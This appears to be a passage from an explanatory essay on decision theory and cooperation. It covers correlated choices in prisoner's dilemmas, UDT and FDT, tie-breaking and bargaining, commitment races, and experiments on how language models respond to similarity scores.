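Oesterheld uses the story of a devious postal worker to illustrate how information can spoil cooperation. A participant in the donation game has written "C" on her postcard. A postal clerk who has watched such games for years, and whose predictions are almost never wrong, tells her that 18 of the other 19 participants will defect and one will cooperate. Her choice is no longer useful evidence about the others, and she can now expect $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects, so she defects.

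The others defect because the clerk has told them much the same thing. Oesterheld adds that they would all defect even if each had heard that everyone else was cooperating, since defecting would then pay $43 and cooperating $38. Each can gain $5 by acting on the information, but they end up worse off than if no one had received it. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase from the writer Paul Almond.

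A UDT agent can avoid this trap because she evaluates policies from the standpoint she had before the clerk spoke. From that standpoint, her adopting a policy of cooperating whatever the clerk says is still evidence that similar participants will adopt it too. If they all do, they get $38 each, and the clerk can no longer make them defect by predicting that they will. Choosing policies helped the cloned guard and inmate in a similar way, by letting them reason from a position they shared.

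Oesterheld recommends being updateless for this reason. Being updateless can also limit the effect of self-knowledge, because someone who evaluates her policy from the perspective she had before noticing her own leaning hasn't yet learned from that leaning what her choice would tell her.

This works only if the other participants are likely to be updateless too. If they respond to the clerk in the ordinary way, a participant who sticks to cooperating loses $5 and gains nothing. It is also unclear how far back she should go. An earlier standpoint may give her more in common with other agents, but it leaves her with less information for judging how similar they are.

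### Kindness, similarity and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, who helped develop FairBot and PrudentBot, distinguishes three reasons to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The first is kindness, or caring about the other player. The second is similarity, which correlates the two players' decisions. The third is reciprocity, where the other player may predict what the agent will do and respond to that prediction. Similarity and reciprocity contribute to C in different ways.

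Christiano applies this to the game between two distant civilisations, in which cooperating carries a 1% risk of death and defecting gives the other player a 2% risk. Let K be how much the agent values the other player's survival compared with her own. By cooperating, she spares him a 2% risk, which is worth 2% × K to her. Her cooperating also raises the probability that he cooperates by C, which reduces her own risk by 2% × C. She should therefore cooperate if K + C is above 0.5. (This is an approximation. If he cooperates, he takes on a 1% risk himself, which a kind player would also count.)

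Christiano finds the part due to similarity very hard to estimate. It is probably above zero but could be extremely small, since other things the agent has seen, such as other people playing the game, likely screen off much of the correlation. Christiano expects the effective correlation to be larger, perhaps much larger, for a UDT agent.

Reciprocity helps only if the other player can predict the agent and acts on his prediction. Suppose he is 30 percentage points more likely to predict cooperation if she cooperates, and 80 percentage points more likely to cooperate if he predicts it. Reciprocity then adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to C. If similarity adds another 0.1 and K is 0.2, the total is 0.54, just enough for her to cooperate, although none of the three would have been enough alone.

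People who discussed Christiano's proposal disagreed about how well humans predict each other. One said it is fairly easy to tell which friends will cooperate, partly because people are honest about how they reason if asked. Another thought the contribution couldn't be close to 1, since a prediction also depends on things the agent has already settled, such as her past behaviour. Both could be right, because if a friend predicts her accurately from her past behaviour, and she knows this, his accuracy gives her present choice little extra weight as evidence.

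Predictions can matter to a CDT agent too, but only if she might be part of one. Neal considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, who can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and the simulation cares about the real person, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average, so CDT recommends it.

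One commenter questioned whether similarity and reciprocity are separate, because people may have evolved to be kind after their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for the same reasons. Their kindness would then be a sort of built-in prediction about whoever they meet. The commenter suggested separating what an agent knew before some moment from the thinking she does afterwards instead, but doubted that this distinction would be clear-cut either.

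Christiano replied that the distinction is real and important, but that there may be other sources of correlation. If people learned to be kind specifically when others were likely to be kind, that would count as reciprocity. The distinction does seem useful, because a change in the situation can affect one source and not the other. For example, if the agent hid her reasoning from the other player, he would find it harder to predict her, but they would be just as similar. In cases like the evolved kindness, though, it may be unclear how to add the two contributions without counting the same cause twice.

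Christiano also considers a large universe in which many pairs face the same choice. If an agent cooperates, she should expect slightly more cooperation from everyone who reasons like her. Those people bear the costs, while the people they are playing against get the benefits. If she cares about both groups equally, cooperating is worthwhile even if C is tiny on average, since each act of cooperation prevents twice as much risk as it creates. But if she cares mainly about people who reason like her, she may do better to defect, because they bear the costs.

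### Correlation that comes from a prior

All these estimates rely on someone's judgement of how similar the players are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent that derives C from its general beliefs about the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent revises its beliefs about its environment when it observes something, but this agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behaviour as well as everything else. It therefore treats its own acts as evidence about which universe it is in, and so about how other agents will act, and it chooses as EDT recommends.

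For example, the agent might think the other player probably follows the same policy. Cooperating would then rule out universes in which that shared policy is to defect. Meulemans and colleagues measure such links by comparing a universe's prior probability with the probability it would have if the agent's policy and environment were independent. If the two are independent in every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent and defects.

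Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two such agents, which are identical but don't know it. Each cares only about the current round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent therefore needs a C above 0.5 to cooperate. Before the first round, each agent assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy having been drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

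Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, given that the other player did too. If the agents are copies, the record of joint defection required one such policy, so its probability is m. If they are independent, it required two, so its probability is m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are copies is now:

α/(α + (1 − α) × m)

This is also the agent's C, because a copy would do whatever the agent does and an independent player would not respond to the agent's choice. The table gives an example with invented values of m.

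| Rounds of joint defection so far | m | C if α is 0.2 | C if α is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Very many | 0.1 | They already cooperate | 0.34 |

Agents that start with an α of 0.2 defect for three rounds. By then, their choices have matched often enough for them to think they are probably copies, so they cooperate from the fourth round on. Agents that start at 0.05 never become confident enough to cooperate. Watching the other player raises C here, whereas watching other people play the donation game lowered it, because the agents here are learning whether their choices are correlated at all.

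In a one-shot game, the agents have no record to learn from. They are in the first row of the table, where C equals α, so whether they cooperate depends entirely on their prior. Even in the repeated game, two identical agents can defect forever because their prior was slightly too sceptical. Their predictions about what will happen are accurate, and since they never cooperate, they never find out what would have happened if they had.

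Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because simpler hypotheses deserve higher probabilities. Describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones, because one description covers both copies. They also proved that a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate, always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent.

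This is a more principled source of correlation than an intuition about similarity, and it doesn't require deciding whether two agents run the same function. But the proof shows only that there is some link on average, so a particular pair of near-copies might still fall below the threshold. A program's length also depends on the programming language it's written in. Two designers who measured simplicity in different languages could therefore build agents that assign different values of C to the same opponent, and one agent might cooperate where the other defects.

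## What remains undecided when the correlation is known

If every agent used a reliable method to calculate C, that would settle the twin case, because the players have the same options and payoffs and do well by acting alike. In other games, agents can know exactly how their choices are linked and still not know what to do.

### Copies that have to act differently

In UDT as Wei Dai first described it in 2009, an agent chose one output at a time. After making an observation, it considered what would follow from each output it could give in response, and gave the one with the best consequences. Dai assumed that choosing each act this way would produce the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found a counterexample.

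An agent learns that someone has just copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and has to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. If they choose the same letter, they get nothing. To evaluate A, copy 1 has to suppose that it chooses A and work out what copy 2 would then do. There are three simple possibilities:

- Copy 2 would choose the same letter. Then A and B are both worth nothing.
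- Copy 2 would choose the opposite letter. Then A and B are both worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.
- Copy 2's choice is independent, and it chooses A with probability q. Then A is worth $10 × (1 − q) and B is worth $10 × q. Copy 2 makes the same estimate about copy 1, so both prefer the same letter and again get nothing.

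Changing the value of C therefore doesn't help. If each copy could toss its own coin, they would get $5 on average, only half of what is available.

Dai's solution was for the agent to set its number aside at first and compare whole policies.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they choose the same policy, and each then looks up the action for its own number. People call this version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1.0.

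Dai asked whether copies running UDT1.0 could find the answer by considering how their choices are correlated, and they can't. Some readers thought UDT1.0 could already handle the problem. One correctly pointed out that a programmer could build an agent that chooses single acts but expects copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B, so that each copy would be right to do its part. But the programmer would then be supplying the answer by building in those expectations.

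Choosing a policy is much harder than choosing an act. *UDT1.01*, the first of ten posts on turning UDT into a usable algorithm, explains how fast the number of policies grows. Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a row, each with two options, and sees either a red or a green light between choices. It could find itself in 1,023 situations, so it has 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits.

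The agent also has to know in advance how its environment would respond to each policy, since a predictor may react to what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. *UDT1.01* objects that people who discuss UDT usually put this knowledge into the agent's prior without explaining where it came from. An environment could reward a single policy and punish all the others, so no method of learning does well in every environment. The post concludes that further progress requires restricting the kinds of environment an agent might face.

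These drawbacks are negligible for two copies and two letters. But Dai thought the solution was straightforward only when all the agents have the same source code and preferences.

### Ties between equally good policies

The numbered copies had two best policies and needed to settle on the same one. In the volunteer's dilemma that loops described, any of 1,000 numbered agents can pay $1 to get $1,000,000 for everyone who stays out. That problem has 1,000 best policies.

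Without serial numbers, the agents would all act alike, so they should stay out. If the agents have serial numbers, an FDT agent who chooses policies can compare policies that assign different acts to different numbers. No policy does better than having exactly one agent volunteer, which gives an average payoff of about $999,000.

There are 1,000 policies of this kind, one for each serial number, and FDT has no rule for choosing among them. loops points out that identical agents will break the tie the same way and so pick the same volunteer, but agents who implement FDT differently might not.

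For example, suppose each agent is equally likely to be built to take the first or the last of the 1,000 tied policies. Agent 1 volunteers only if it takes the first, and agent 1,000 only if it takes the last. There is a 25% chance that neither volunteers, in which case everyone gets nothing. If each agent picked one of the policies at random, the chance that nobody volunteers would be 37%. These agents have the same beliefs, payoffs and decision theory, and differ only in how they handle ties.

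A shared convention such as "the lowest number volunteers" would solve the problem, but someone has to give it to all the agents beforehand. Researchers who train AI systems to cooperate with unfamiliar partners have had the same difficulty. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. The players have agreed on a learning algorithm but have no shared names for the levers. If each picks one of the nine better levers at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both instead pull the tenth lever, which they can identify by its different reward, they earn 0.9.

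An earlier algorithm called other-play finds the odd lever by ignoring differences of labelling. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can still fail when several incompatible policies are equally good by its standard. They proved that adding a shared tie-breaking function makes the algorithm optimal, but found this unsatisfying because the research aimed to avoid arbitrary conventions. They suggested studying players who share only high-level ideas about how to learn, not code or random seeds. Two LDT agents from different developers would be in a similar position.

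Agents could also avoid the tie by randomising. A reader of loops's post asked whether a good decision theory needs to pick one direction to fall in, when it could toss a coin. If each of the 1,000 agents volunteered independently with a probability of about 0.7%, the chance of no volunteers would be only 0.1%. The average payoff would be about $992,000, around $7,000 less than with a convention. That loss seems small, though for the two numbered copies, doing without a convention cost half the prize. The agents also need independent sources of randomness, which loops's agents don't have.

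Any convention for breaking ties also puts some agent at a disadvantage. Which agent volunteers makes no difference from the shared standpoint, but it matters to the agent who has to do it. Before learning its number, an agent would be glad for everyone to follow FDT. But loops notes that an agent who already knows its number wouldn't commit to FDT if it expected the tie to be broken against it.

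### Correlated agents with different goals

What it means for the other player to "do the same" is clear in a prisoner's dilemma but less clear when the players want different things. Suppose Alice wants to build a museum and Bob wants to build a hospital. Each secretly backs one project, and a project goes ahead only if both back it. The payoffs below measure how much each values the result.

| | Bob backs the museum | Bob backs the hospital |
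|---|---|---|
| Alice backs the museum | Alice 9, Bob 2 | 0 each |
| Alice backs the hospital | 0 each | 4 each |

Now suppose they know that their choices are perfectly correlated. One interpretation is that they will back the same project. Alice then expects 9 from backing the museum and 4 from backing the hospital, so she backs the museum. Bob expects 2 from the museum and 4 from the hospital, so he backs the hospital. They get nothing because they backed different projects, and their choices were not correlated in the way they assumed.

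Another interpretation is that they will make the same kind of choice, so each backs their own favourite or each backs the other's. Either way, they back different projects and get nothing. Both would be better off with either the museum or the hospital, but neither interpretation leads them to either one.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on which outcome to reach together. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes would benefit everyone, but the players disagree about which to aim for. DiGiovanni thinks people often assume that a solution to the first kind will also work for the second.

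The cloned guard and inmate chose a policy from a shared standpoint, having begun as one agent who could have ended up in either role. Alice and Bob were never one agent, so the same reasoning may not apply to them. If each were equally likely to turn out to be Alice or Bob, they would expect 5.5 from the museum and 4 from the hospital, so they would pick the museum. But Bob can reasonably ask why he should accept 2 instead of 4 for the sake of a goal he has never had.

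Taking the average also means counting Alice's points as worth the same as Bob's. If we recorded Bob's payoffs on a scale three times as large, his 2 and 4 would become 6 and 12. The averages would then be 7.5 for the museum and 8 for the hospital, so they would pick the hospital instead, even though Bob's preferences had not changed.

Suppose Alice and Bob can both see the same random number and use it to decide which project to back. They could then compromise by giving each project some chance of being chosen. The table shows the recommendation under each of four well-known standards.

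| Standard | Chance of the museum | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 9 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining solution (highest product of the two gains) | 60% | 7 | 2.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (each gets the same fraction of the most they could get) | 53% | 6.63 | 2.95 |
| Equal payoffs | 0% | 4 | 4 |

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies a version of this problem in which agents with different values are correlated across a very large universe and can't communicate. Treutlein argues against putting everyone's payoffs on a common scale and letting that scale implicitly determine the compromise. The Nash bargaining solution doesn't need a common scale, since multiplying Bob's payoffs by three leaves the recommended lottery unchanged. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that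 people pick because they expect others to pick it.

Treutlein also proves that the Nash bargaining solution is a "dependency equilibrium", a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that allows for correlated choices. In such an equilibrium, each player chooses the act with the highest expected utility, judging each act by what she thinks the others are likely to do if she takes it. Correlated agents could therefore settle on the Nash solution, but the proof doesn't show that they would. Alice and Bob could also settle on always building the museum, or always building the hospital, because neither gains by backing a project alone.

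Treutlein shows that the Nash solution isn't always stable in larger groups, because some of the cooperators can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise together. For instance, two agents who can help each other with few resources might prefer to leave out a third whose goals take a lot of resources to serve.

Agents who share a goal don't need to bargain, because they all want the same result. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), people each submit a strategy to a common pool, and some of them want to maximise everyone's total welfare. Under FDT, such a person asks what everyone with that aim should submit, and treats their submissions as a single decision. The paper compares this with choosing the best response to a fixed set of other submissions. Both approaches favour making altruism conditional, so participants in this game don't have to settle which decision theory is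 right.

When agents' goals differ, people often suggest that they should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if nearly everyone makes the same commitment with the same idea of fairness. Sharing a decision theory doesn't guarantee this, because agents may still apply it differently. There is also no single best way to bargain that they could all discover, because what works depends on the other party.

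Even a small disagreement can cause a large loss. Suppose Alice insists on the 7 she would get from the Nash solution, and Bob insists on the 2.95 he would get from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If Alice gets 7, Bob can get at most 2.8, which is 0.15 less than he demands. If neither will accept less, they both get nothing.

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when the two sides disagree about what is fair. Each offers a series of outcomes that are progressively less favourable to itself and slightly worse for the other side. Alice and Bob might meet at 6.6 for her and 2.75 for him. This wastes a little value, but neither gains by holding out for a more favourable standard, because each ends up with less than the other was willing to give. DiGiovanni points out that someone who expects the other side to back down has a reason not to take part. The procedure also has to be in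 place before the two sides make their demands.

Dai concluded from the numbered copies that considering correlations may never yield a general way for agents with different goals to reach a "good and fair" outcome, since it isn't always enough even for copies of one agent. Dai suggested instead specifying a fair way to merge preferences and then working out how to get agents to join. Alice and Bob would have to accept one row of the table as fair, and whoever did worse under it would have a reason to stay out.

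### Defecting against a large correlated group

An agent can also gain by being less correlated with others. In August 2009, soon after Yudkowsky had sketched TDT, Dai proposed a game with three AI players. Two run TDT but have different goals, and you design the third. The TDT players read your program's code, and then two of the three players, chosen at random, play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing.

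If you submit a CDT program, each TDT player has an even chance of facing the other TDT player or your program. Cooperating gives it 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 on average and defecting gives it 1, so it cooperates. Your program defects and gets 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5, so you do better by submitting the CDT program, whichever decision theory you follow yourself. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners".

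The same thing can happen in a larger population. With these payoffs, a player gives up 1 point by cooperating and gives the other player 5, so cooperating is the better choice when C is above 0.2. Suppose 90% of players belong to one correlated group and 10% to another, the two groups choose independently, and nobody can tell who belongs to which. Members of the large group have a C of 0.9 and cooperate, while members of the small group have a C of 0.1 and defect. The cooperators average 4.5 points and the defectors 5.5.

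Yudkowsky agreed that a small group might get away with this, but thought the conditions were hard to meet. If every small group reasons this way, together they form a large correlated group, and defecting becomes less attractive. An agent also can't easily leave a large group by adding noise to its decisions, because others in the group would have the same idea. Yudkowsky compared a lack of correlation to a non-renewable resource. He suggested that designers should avoid making their AI systems more correlated with others than they already are, although he stressed that he was unsure about all of this.

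He also asked what would happen if the TDT players decided to defect whenever you submitted a CDT program. In the larger population, the large group could adopt the policy of cooperating only if the small group does. The small group would then get 1 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so it should cooperate. But if the small group has already settled on defecting, the large group gets 4.5 by cooperating and only 1 by carrying out its threat to defect. The result depends on which group has to treat the other's policy as fixed.

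### Logical order

The agents in these examples can't see each other choose, so the order of their decisions in time doesn't matter. Yudkowsky and Dai therefore looked for a logical order. One decision comes logically before another if the second agent takes the first decision as given, while the first agent can consider how the second would respond. Yudkowsky said his theory was incomplete on this point, which he thought was the main issue behind Dai's example.

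Dai suggested that the order might depend on who can simulate whom. If Alice can work out what Bob will do but he can't work out what she will do, then his decision comes first. This would settle the order in some cases, but it can leave an agent worse off for being the better predictor, which would be odd. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If Bob is certain to go straight and Alice knows it, she has to swerve or crash.

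Other participants in the discussion pointed out that going second isn't always worse. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who can predict her opponent always wins. Yudkowsky thought that if both players want to go first, neither is likely to succeed, so he doubted that there is one fixed logical order.

More computing power can also destroy a correlation that both players would like to keep. Dai imagined two similar agents who play a prisoner's dilemma in turn. The second has enough computing power to work out the first one's move exactly. This knowledge screens off the correlation, so the second agent defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. A UDT agent can ignore the move it sees, but Dai's theory didn't specify whether it should also ignore the results of its own calculations.

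### Commitment races

A decade later, in *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described what could happen if agents compete to commit first. He called agents who choose only by consequences both "bullies" and "cowards", because they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. Such an agent wants to commit before it learns what others have committed to. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver notices in time.

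Whether an agent commits "first" again depends on how much it has learned about the others when it commits, not on clock time. Just by thinking about what another agent will do, an agent can discover a commitment it would rather not have known about. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands too much. One judges demands by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later, they go to war.

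Becoming updateless doesn't clearly solve this. A UDT agent already acts on the policy it would have wanted to commit to, but Kokotajlo likens going updateless to making a great many commitments at once. DiGiovanni adds that if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are playing Chicken again, and neither can react to the other.

For example, suppose each driver loses 10 points in a crash. If only one driver swerves, she loses 1 point and the other gains 1, and if both swerve, neither gains nor loses. A driver who thinks the other's choice is independent of hers should go straight if she is more than 90% sure that he will swerve. If both drivers are 95% sure, both go straight and crash. Exact copies who knew they were copies would both swerve, because for them going straight means a crash. So the correlation would prevent the crash, but a driver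 who is confident that the other will swerve would rather not be correlated with him.

Martín Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that agents face a basic trade-off. An agent that lets its act depend on what it learns about another agent can respond well, but the other agent can exploit this. Ignoring the information prevents that exploitation, but the agent may then stick to a terrible policy that it chose when it knew very little. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't avoid the trade-off, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, and other agents could exploit that too.

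Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which acts should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and may then fail to coordinate. FDT doesn't solve this problem, since it takes the agent's prior as given. If that prior favours committing without further thought, an FDT agent will do so.

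One reader suggested that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate, so they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that such an agent would do worse in some unusual problems involving logical facts. Soto doubted that observation and calculation can be sharply separated, and thought some agents might still exploit those who followed the rule. The proposal seems attractive if everyone adopts it, but an agent who adopts it alone gives up some bargaining power.

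Other proposals try to make clashes less harmful. One would give every commitment a waiting period, after which its maker could confirm or withdraw it in light of what others have done. This could start a new race over the confirmations, and everyone would first have to accept the waiting period. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that agents could avoid simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only to stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

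A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes one that would leave each agent at least as well off as if it had fully given in to the others' demands. For example, if Alice would get 6.63 by giving in to Bob, and Bob would get 2.8 by giving in to Alice, the change would give them at least these amounts instead of nothing.

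The agenda cites 2024 work that gives conditions under which each agent would choose to use the same improvement, and it aims to relax some of that work's assumptions. It also raises the concern that an agent who commits too late might lose the chance to use such an improvement, so even a method for limiting the damage from commitment races may depend on who commits first.

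## Experiments that vary how similar AI agents are told they are

Two strangers who play a game once have to guess how similar they are. With AI agents, a third party can ask both the same questions beforehand, compare their answers and show them a similarity score. Researchers have studied how agents use such a score, first in games where people design the agents and later with language models.

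### Games with a difference signal

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) changes the game between programs so that they no longer read each other's code. Two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy receives one number measuring how different the two policies are, then chooses an act. This needs much less transparency than exchanging code. It also suits machine learning better, because a neural network can't easily take another network of its own size as input.

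Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which players either give the other player 3 points by cooperating or give themselves 1 point by defecting. Each principal picks a threshold for her policy. Each policy then receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. It cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold.

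If Alice and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate and each gets 3. Suppose Alice lowers hers to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates 80% of the time and Bob's 90%. She gains 0.2 by defecting more often and loses 0.3 because Bob's policy cooperates less, which leaves her with 2.9. Raising her threshold would also lower her score, so the pair is an equilibrium. Bob's probability of cooperating falls half as much as Alice's, which has the same effect as a C of 0.5. In this game, cooperating gives a higher expected score than defecting when C is above 1/3.

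As in the game between programs, a principal who follows CDT can accept this calculation. Oesterheld and colleagues took the principals' point of view to avoid the dispute about what the policy itself should do.

The signal allows other equilibria besides full cooperation. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both principals choose it, and a shared threshold of 0.5 makes the policies cooperate only half the time. Two policies that always defect are also an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself, including unequal outcomes. But both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on if the payoffs have a fixed cost and benefit, the measure treats the players alike and rates copies as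 most similar, and one further technical condition holds. Otherwise, the principal getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

Neural networks had trouble finding cooperative equilibria on their own. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of them on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which a policy can cooperate to any degree. Full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. The two networks were trained in turn, each to score better against the other. None of the 26 pairs that started from random settings learned to cooperate. A network that cooperates only with similar opponents does well only if its opponent follows the same rule, and neither network started with that rule.

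Oesterheld and colleagues then trained each network in advance to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. After this preparation, the networks cooperated almost fully at first and then less, with 26 of 28 pairs settling on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was about −2.77. Cooperative equilibria therefore exist in this game and training can reach them, but the networks needed the advance training to get there.

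### Language models with similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine ordinary language models respond to such a signal, which nobody designed them to use. They gave each model the rules of a one-shot game and told it to maximise its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

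Kundu and colleagues also told the model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They defined similarity as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent could see the figure too. Models answered with a probability for each act, and the researchers took ten samples per decision. They had dropped an earlier prompt, which read only "you are X% similar to your opponent", because models interpreted it in at least three different ways.

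| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0% similarity, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to a peak of 70% at 80% similarity, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

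When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had also found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

Six of the models switch to cooperating at about the similarity score one would expect. A player who cooperates in this game loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so cooperating is the better choice only if C is above 0.5. That means a score above 50% if the score is the probability that the other player mirrors the model, and above 75% if it is the probability that the players match. The first scores tested above these thresholds were 60% and 80%. Most models whose reasoning Kundu and colleagues read by hand assumed that an agent who didn't copy them would defect, which is the first reading. A few assumed that it would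 do the opposite of what they did, which is the second. In one sample at 80% similarity, Claude calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, as they would be if the players matched with probability 0.8.

The models that defected at 100% similarity used the causal theorist's argument. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that a player who reasons the same way will also notice this, so both will defect. Claude gave much the same argument at 100%, but at 80% it sometimes calculated expected values instead. It is hard to think of a decision theory on which a player should cooperate with a fairly similar opponent but defect against an identical one.

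Kundu and colleagues also had another language model label the reasoning in all the samples. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of samples. If the models' written reasoning is a reliable guide, this suggests that they cooperated because they expected to gain by it.

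### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned the models' reasoning into a formal definition. Take a game in which all players have the same options and payoffs, and suppose they all follow the same strategy. A player considers switching to another strategy. She assumes that each of the others would make the same switch with probability s, and would otherwise carry on as before. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch would then raise her expected payoff. For two players, a strategy x is an equilibrium if this holds for every alternative y:

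V(x, x) ≥ s × V(y, y) + (1 − s) × V(y, x)

Here V(y, x) is the payoff to a player who uses y against someone using x. The probability s plays the same role as the mirroring probability in earlier examples, and the fallback is whatever the players were already going to do. In larger groups, s can differ from pair to pair. When s is 0, the equilibria under this definition are the Nash equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. When s is 1, a strategy is an equilibrium only if no other shared strategy would be better for everyone, which is how exact copies would choose.

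In the prisoner's dilemma above, two players who both defect get 1 each. If one considers cooperating, her expected payoff is 2s, which is more than 1 if s is above 1/2. Two players who both cooperate get 2 each. If one considers defecting, her expected payoff is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s, which is more than 2 if s is below 1/2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when s is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when s is above 1/2.

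This threshold depends on the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating from 2 points to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the threshold to 1/5 and then 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the score reached between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made little difference to the models' choices. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its switch to cooperation became sharper, as the definition predicts.

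These games have a single threshold because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount, whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the definition implies that mutual defection is an equilibrium only when s is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation only when s is at least 2/3. Between those values, the players have to randomise. For example, when s is 1/2, each cooperates with probability 2/3.

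Kundu and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a similarity equilibrium can turn out. Let R be the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs in the game. If n players all have the same s, an equilibrium gives each of them at least as much as any other shared strategy would, minus:

R × (1 − s^(n − 1))

The proof is that if a player switches, everyone else joins her with probability s^(n − 1), and if they don't all join her, she gets at most R less than if they had. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, R is 3, so an s of 0.9 guarantees each player at least 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 points. Each player actually gets 2, because mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when s is 0.9. With three players and the same R and s, the shortfall could be as much as 0.57 points.

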